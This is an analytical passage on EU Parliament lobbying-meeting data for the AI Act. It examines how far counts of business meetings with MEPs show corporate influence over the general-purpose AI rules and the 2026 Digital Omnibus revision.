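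The second report lists the American Chamber of Commerce, Google and Microsoft as having had by far the most meetings "like in previous years", but the Chamber is not in the first count's top ten. Either the researchers had looked at the earlier years again, or the sentence is loosely worded.

The AIDA clause is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though how much it explains is uncertain. Raising the first count's business share to 66.8% would require removing 166 of its 447 non-business meetings and no business meetings. Most of the rise came from a fall of about eight percentage points in the combined share of academics, public bodies and unclassified lobbyists, while civil society's share fell by only about three. The second report gives no separate figures for those other groups, so the 69% from the first count has no equivalent for 2023.

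A more reliable comparison would apply one selection rule to both periods, leave out records that mention only AIDA, and start in April 2021. Until someone does this, it is safer to quote the 67% for 2023 on its own than as a rise of eleven percentage points.

### What other organisations counted

Kergueno and colleagues used the same public records for Transparency International EU, but counted meetings on all subjects. Of 12,794 published meetings, Google had 50, Facebook 40, Microsoft 28, Apple 18 and Amazon 17, for a total of 153, or 1.2%. AI was one of the main topics of the five companies' meetings, alongside the Digital Services Act and police access to electronic evidence. Google, Facebook and Microsoft together had 0.9% of meetings on all subjects, compared with 5% of the AI meetings in Schyns's count. The two counts cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest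 that these companies were much more prominent in lobbying on AI than in lobbying generally.

The Parliament data is dated 1 February 2020, which looks like a misprint for 2021. Agence Europe's *Only 32% of MEPs reported meetings with lobbies* put the number of published meetings at 8,300 on 30 June 2020, so the total cannot have been 12,794 five months earlier.

Teixeira and colleagues counted 28,344 meetings from July 2019 to June 2022 and broke them down by political group, country and committee, but not by subject or type of lobbyist. LobbyControl published the share of meetings on AI regulation that were with business, but only for the Commission, using data that Corporate Europe Observatory prepared.

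The Transparency Register offers a rough benchmark. Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt (2024), in *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, put business at 55% or more of the register's entries and civil society at 30%. The absolute numbers in LobbyControl's method sheet give business only 51%, even with think tanks, consultancies and law firms counted as business. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear?* uses a larger, more recent version of the register and gives 47% for companies and trade associations and 27% for NGOs.

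The register leaves out most public authorities, so the 69% is the fairer figure to compare with it. On that basis, business had a clearly larger share of the AI meetings than of the register, and civil society, at 16%, had a much smaller one. The 56% share looks close to what one would expect from any of the register figures above.

None of these organisations published a business share for MEPs' meetings on AI that could independently check Corporate Europe Observatory's figures. One could be calculated from the data in Integrity Watch EU or from the dataset that Utrecht University offers for download. Filtering either source by the names of the fourteen negotiators would also produce a figure for them alone, which both counts lack.

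## Judging what the counts say about influence and change over time

A meeting record is evidence that a lobbyist had access to an MEP. Influence means the MEP then did something they would not otherwise have done, such as tabling a different amendment or accepting a weaker compromise. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that access led to influence, and its main example from Parliament is the treatment of general-purpose AI in spring 2023.

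### The argument from March 2023

By March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache had proposed classifying as high-risk those AI systems that produce complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT. Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". MEPs' meetings on AI peaked that month, at 67. Parliament then chose a tiered approach, in which general-purpose AI would not be high-risk by default but foundation models and generative models would be subject to separate requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that companies' attempts to reduce regulation "appear to have been successful".

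The order of events fits this conclusion. Schyns reported in February that Parliament had taken a step towards treating generative systems as high-risk, so companies could have known about the idea before the March peak. Parliament softened it after the peak. During the trilogues, Microsoft told governments that it welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach".

But events could have happened in the same order even if the meetings had made no difference. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave MEPs a reason to write new rules and lobbyists of every kind a reason to ask for meetings. The committees were also two months from their vote, when lobbying would be expected to increase anyway. The 67 meetings include those with civil society, academics and public bodies. The American Chamber of Commerce, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together had 19, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not say what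 share of the month's meetings were with business.

The co-rapporteurs also needed votes. Benifei (2025), in *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, describes holding together a broad, politically mixed majority in which some groups wanted simpler rules and economic growth while others wanted explicit bans. Voss belonged to the EPP, the largest group in Parliament, and a compromise with it would probably have produced lighter duties even if no company had asked for a meeting that March.

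Parliament also added duties that companies opposed. Article 28b of its text required providers of foundation models to deal with "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models also had to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. Google and Microsoft asked governments to remove the copyright duty. Sarah Chander of EDRi, by contrast, complained that Parliament's text covered these models only "to a limited extent".

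Whether Parliament gave way therefore depends on the starting point. Its text was weaker than the co-rapporteurs' March proposal but stricter than the Commission's original bill, which had no rules for general-purpose AI. The March proposal applied high-risk requirements only to systems that generate complex text without human oversight, so Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the retreat when it says Parliament moved away from such requirements for "all general purpose AI systems".

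Its account of the final law has a similar problem. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner organisations said one-sided influence had left general-purpose AI with only "a few transparency obligations". Kai Zenner's *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* lists further duties for providers of the most powerful models, who must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Zenner ran Voss's office and had an interest in defending the result, but Article 55 of the Act contains these duties.

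The three organisations blame much of the weakening on the French and German governments. They counted twelve high-level meetings between the German government and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, from June to November 2023. Parliament's records would not include these meetings. If lobbying did weaken the final rules on general-purpose AI, much of that lobbying may have taken place outside Parliament.

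### What the groups had proposed in 2022

The political groups had disagreed about general-purpose AI long before March 2023. MEPs tabled their amendments by June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Schyns sets out the main positions:

| Group | Amendment | Proposal for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA and The Left | 1415, 1424, 1455 | High-risk if a system's uses are undetermined |
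| EPP | 1976 | A limited check on risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Renew | 404 | Original providers comply only with rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| ECR | 2284 | No duties merely because a system is general-purpose |

Schyns notes that these differences mirror the divide in the groups' meetings with industry and civil society. Svenja Hahn and her Renew colleagues justified their amendment as a way of "addressing the roles of the various actors" who develop and deploy AI. Google, Microsoft and their trade associations also argued that responsibility should fall on the right company in the supply chain. In practice, this usually meant the company that adapted a model for a particular use.

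The similarity is real, but MEPs' prior political views could explain both their amendments and their meetings. An MEP who already prefers lighter regulation is likely to propose it and to accept invitations from companies that want it. Lobbyists also have reason to visit MEPs who agree with them, since those MEPs can table their wording. Porche found the same division in meetings on all subjects during the first year of the current term, with more civil society contact on the left and more industry contact on the right. Because the pattern appears across all subjects, it is weak evidence that lobbying changed a group's position on the AI Act.

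The match is also imperfect. The EPP accepted more duties than Renew, and the ECR proposed the fewest of all. Yet the ECR had at most 26% of industry meetings, since the EPP, Renew, the Greens and The Left had 74%. Its share was probably well below 26%, because the remainder also included the Socialists and Democrats' meetings.

Hahn's wording has another possible source. According to Schyns, the amendment followed a proposal from the Council, where governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI in 2021. Companies lobbied the Council too, so they may still have influenced the text, but a meeting with Hahn isn't needed to explain it.

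The first count also runs to January 2023, so it includes meetings held up to seven months after the deadline for amendments. Those meetings cannot have influenced the amendments. A stronger test would use only meetings held before the deadline and compare MEPs within the same group. If EPP members who met Google proposed lighter rules than EPP members who did not, party politics would be a less convincing explanation for the difference.

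### What participants and company papers add

Subject lines rarely show what a lobbyist asked for, so accounts from people who attended the meetings, such as van Sparrentak, are valuable. Besides asking for flexibility, OpenAI assured her that it did "all they could to ensure safe AI", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. She met Microsoft's ethics team, which wanted voluntary commitments, in March 2023, the peak month.

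Van Sparrentak did not say that either company had changed her mind. Her group had proposed some of the strictest rules for general-purpose AI, so it opposed what the companies wanted. Both meetings would count as business meetings, just as meetings with a sympathetic MEP would.

Other institutions' documents are more precise. Minutes released by the Commission show that in March 2023 Microsoft asked it to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Under that approach, most duties would fall on the companies that use a model for a specific purpose. The Swedish government released papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states during the trilogues. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt foundation models that were not placed on the market. In a 134-page paper, Meta set its suggested wording beside the three institutions'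 texts and gave reasons for changing dozens of articles.

Readers can use these papers to compare what a company asked for with the law that followed, which they cannot do with a meeting count. The papers also show how quickly companies learned what was happening in the negotiations. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft sent governments a revised position calling for rules on only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, it became public that negotiators were considering a separate tier for such models.

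However, the papers went to governments and the Commission, and the public cannot obtain MEPs' own papers about their meetings through freedom of information requests. Microsoft probably made similar arguments to MEPs in March 2023, but the Commission's minutes do not show what the company told any particular negotiator.

### Replies from companies and negotiators

Google and Meta did not respond to Schyns's request for comment in 2023, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" the request. BSA, the software association whose letter opposed rules on general-purpose AI, responded that the rules would cover technology used mainly in low-risk ways and that developers would face "sometimes technically insurmountable requirements". Microsoft had argued in an open letter that a provider could not meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what its tool would be used for.

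These are technical claims, and lawmakers had good reason to hear them. Developers knew the most about their models' training data, computing power and uses, but a Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that they rarely disclosed enough of this information. MEPs needed it to write rules for the models. Zenner makes a similar argument about the period after the law passed, urging companies and other interested parties to share their expertise because the Commission relies on it for guidelines and the code of practice.

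This justifies meeting companies, but it doesn't explain why they should have had three times as many meetings on AI as academics and research institutes in the first count. Because companies withheld so much, their claims were harder to check, which was a reason for MEPs to hear from more independent researchers.

Zenner supports documentation duties for providers of AI models, with stricter rules for a few very powerful models. He argues that a law based only on intended uses would have freed model providers, "often large US tech companies", from regulation, and their European customers would have faced fines without the information they needed to comply. His position does not fit the idea that MEPs and staff who meet many businesses end up supporting Big Tech. Other businesses had an interest in the documentation duties, so contact with industry could have pushed MEPs towards regulating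 Big Tech as well as away from it.

Schyns asked Voss about SME Connect, a network for small businesses whose supporters include large technology companies. Voss replied that it only hosts discussions, takes no position of its own and gives MEPs no written input. That answers the suggestion that the network itself lobbies, but such events still give its large supporters a way to meet MEPs.

Benifei's 2025 account attributes the rules on general-purpose AI to the spread of tools such as GPT-4 and image generators, whose training and risks were often opaque. He doesn't discuss company lobbying, but he recalls hearing from people whom welfare algorithms had wrongly flagged for fraud and from associations worried about surveillance.

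### Comparing one parliamentary term with the next

Comparisons over time are harder since the 2023 reform, which largely explains the 314% rise in published meetings that Porche found in the first year of the current term. In a newer count, Transparency International EU found almost as many meetings in less than two years of this term as in all five years of the last:

| | 2019–2024 term | Current term |
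|---|---|---|
| Who had to publish | Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs; all MEPs from November 2023 | All MEPs |
| Published meetings | 64,151 | 63,518 by 27 April 2026 |
| Average per month | About 1,070 | About 2,900 |

The monthly average in the current term is about 2.7 times that of the last, whereas Porche's 314% increase means that meetings more than quadrupled. Porche compared the current term with the start of the last one, when the earlier rule was still new. The average for the whole of the last term also includes later years, when more MEPs were publishing, and several months under the new rule. Either way, a company whose published meetings have doubled since the last term may not be lobbying any more than before.

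### Meta and the far right

The difference in rules matters most for a finding published in January 2026. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that Meta met far-right MEPs only once in the last term but had already met them 38 times in this one. It counts the ECR, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations groups as far right. It does not mention that most MEPs had no duty to publish their meetings for most of the last term.

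The general growth in records is too small to explain the whole difference. One meeting in five years is about 0.3 in the first eighteen months of a term. Multiplying that by four, in line with Porche's figures, gives one or two meetings, far fewer than 38.

But an average for the whole Parliament is a poor guide to MEPs on the far right. Members of Identity and Democracy, the main far-right group of the last term apart from the ECR, published only 2.5 meetings each on all subjects in three years. Meta could have met them several times without leaving a record. If two such meetings went unpublished, counting them would lower the ratio from 38 to one to about 13 to one. There are also more far-right MEPs to meet. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* puts their number at about 180 after the 2024 election.

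The current figure is probably also too low. Porche found that the Patriots, the third-largest group, had published only 4% of all meetings, and that nearly 40% of the members of Europe of Sovereign Nations and non-attached MEPs had published none.

Comparisons within the current term are more reliable, because the same rule has applied throughout. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told The Parliament Magazine that Meta met the Patriots more than any other group between December 2025 and January 2026. Two months is a short period, but the wider duty to publish cannot explain this result. Meta also has a plausible motive, since the EPP has sometimes passed laws with far-right votes, which makes those MEPs more useful to a company seeking deregulation. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) accused the EPP of using such a majority during talks on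 revising the AI Act.

Meta has therefore probably increased its contact with far-right MEPs, but the two figures don't show by how much. Evidence for a broader shift among technology companies is weaker. The Brussels Times reported that Google and Microsoft had also increased their far-right meetings, but the January article gives a count only for Meta. The Parliament Magazine found that the three groups had 27% of seats but only 11.8% of contacts with US organisations. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, told The Brussels Times that its meetings with far-right MEPs had not increased, while Meta did not respond.

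### The records in the 2026 revision of the AI Act

The January article was part of a campaign against the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. One part revised the AI Act, and four of the original fourteen negotiators were its shadow rapporteurs: Benifei, Hahn and van Sparrentak for IMCO, and Voss for LIBE. The new co-rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew, according to Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

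These four MEPs offer a better comparison over time than Parliament as a whole, because they had to publish their meetings on the file in both negotiations. The comparison would need to exclude meetings held only by the MEPs' assistants and allow for the much shorter second negotiation.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl relied less on meeting counts this time and more on comparing texts. For example, the Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register AI systems that the companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk. The trade association DOT Europe had asked for this change, and another, DigitalEurope, had called for an end to all registration. At a hearing covered in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, McNamara similarly said that many of the changes mirrored requests from large American companies.

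Matching texts are better evidence of influence than a high number of meetings, but they do not show whose request mattered. DigitalEurope (2026) objected to being treated as a voice for Big Tech. It said its 120 corporate members included manufacturers, health companies and energy firms, each with one vote and the same membership fee. This is a fair reason not to attribute all its positions to a few large members, though equal votes do not guarantee equal influence. The Commission told The Brussels Times that it "firmly rejects" the allegations and that civil society, small businesses and academics had equal opportunities to contribute. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to (*EU*).

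In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Kokalari gave a different reason for the revision. She said companies needed to know whether the high-risk rules applied to them and should not be punished for adding AI to safe products. Companies had asked for much the same thing but, as with the amendments of 2022, an MEP may agree with a company without having been persuaded by it.

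Newer counts cover more meetings but are no easier to interpret:

- **First half of 2025:** Technology companies declared 232 meetings with MEPs, often about AI rules, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.
- **January 2025 to mid-2026:** The Parliament Magazine counted 458 meetings between MEPs and Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Meetings with leading US technology firms rose from 37.1 a month at the end of Joe Biden's presidency to 44.5 under Donald Trump. Both periods fall under the new rule, but the first includes the summer and autumn of 2024, when the new Parliament was still getting started.
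- **Since the 2024 election:** Google had 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*. These figures combine Parliament and the Commission and cover all subjects, so they cannot be compared with Google's 28 AI meetings in the first AI count.

*American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) describes the Financial Times analysis as evidence that American companies have more "influence" than European ones. That evidence consists of meetings and spending, which measure access and effort.

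Counts for individual negotiators are now easier to find, but they are also incomplete. MP of the Week's page *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026) lists 187 meetings with 172 organisations. The page matches meetings to laws by procedure number alone, so it links meetings to only one of the six laws on which he was a shadow rapporteur.

Transparency International EU's *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) examined the meetings of key legislators, including the MEP Jörgen Warborn, alongside companies' lobbying positions on sustainability rules. The same method would suit a study of the AI Act's fourteen negotiators.
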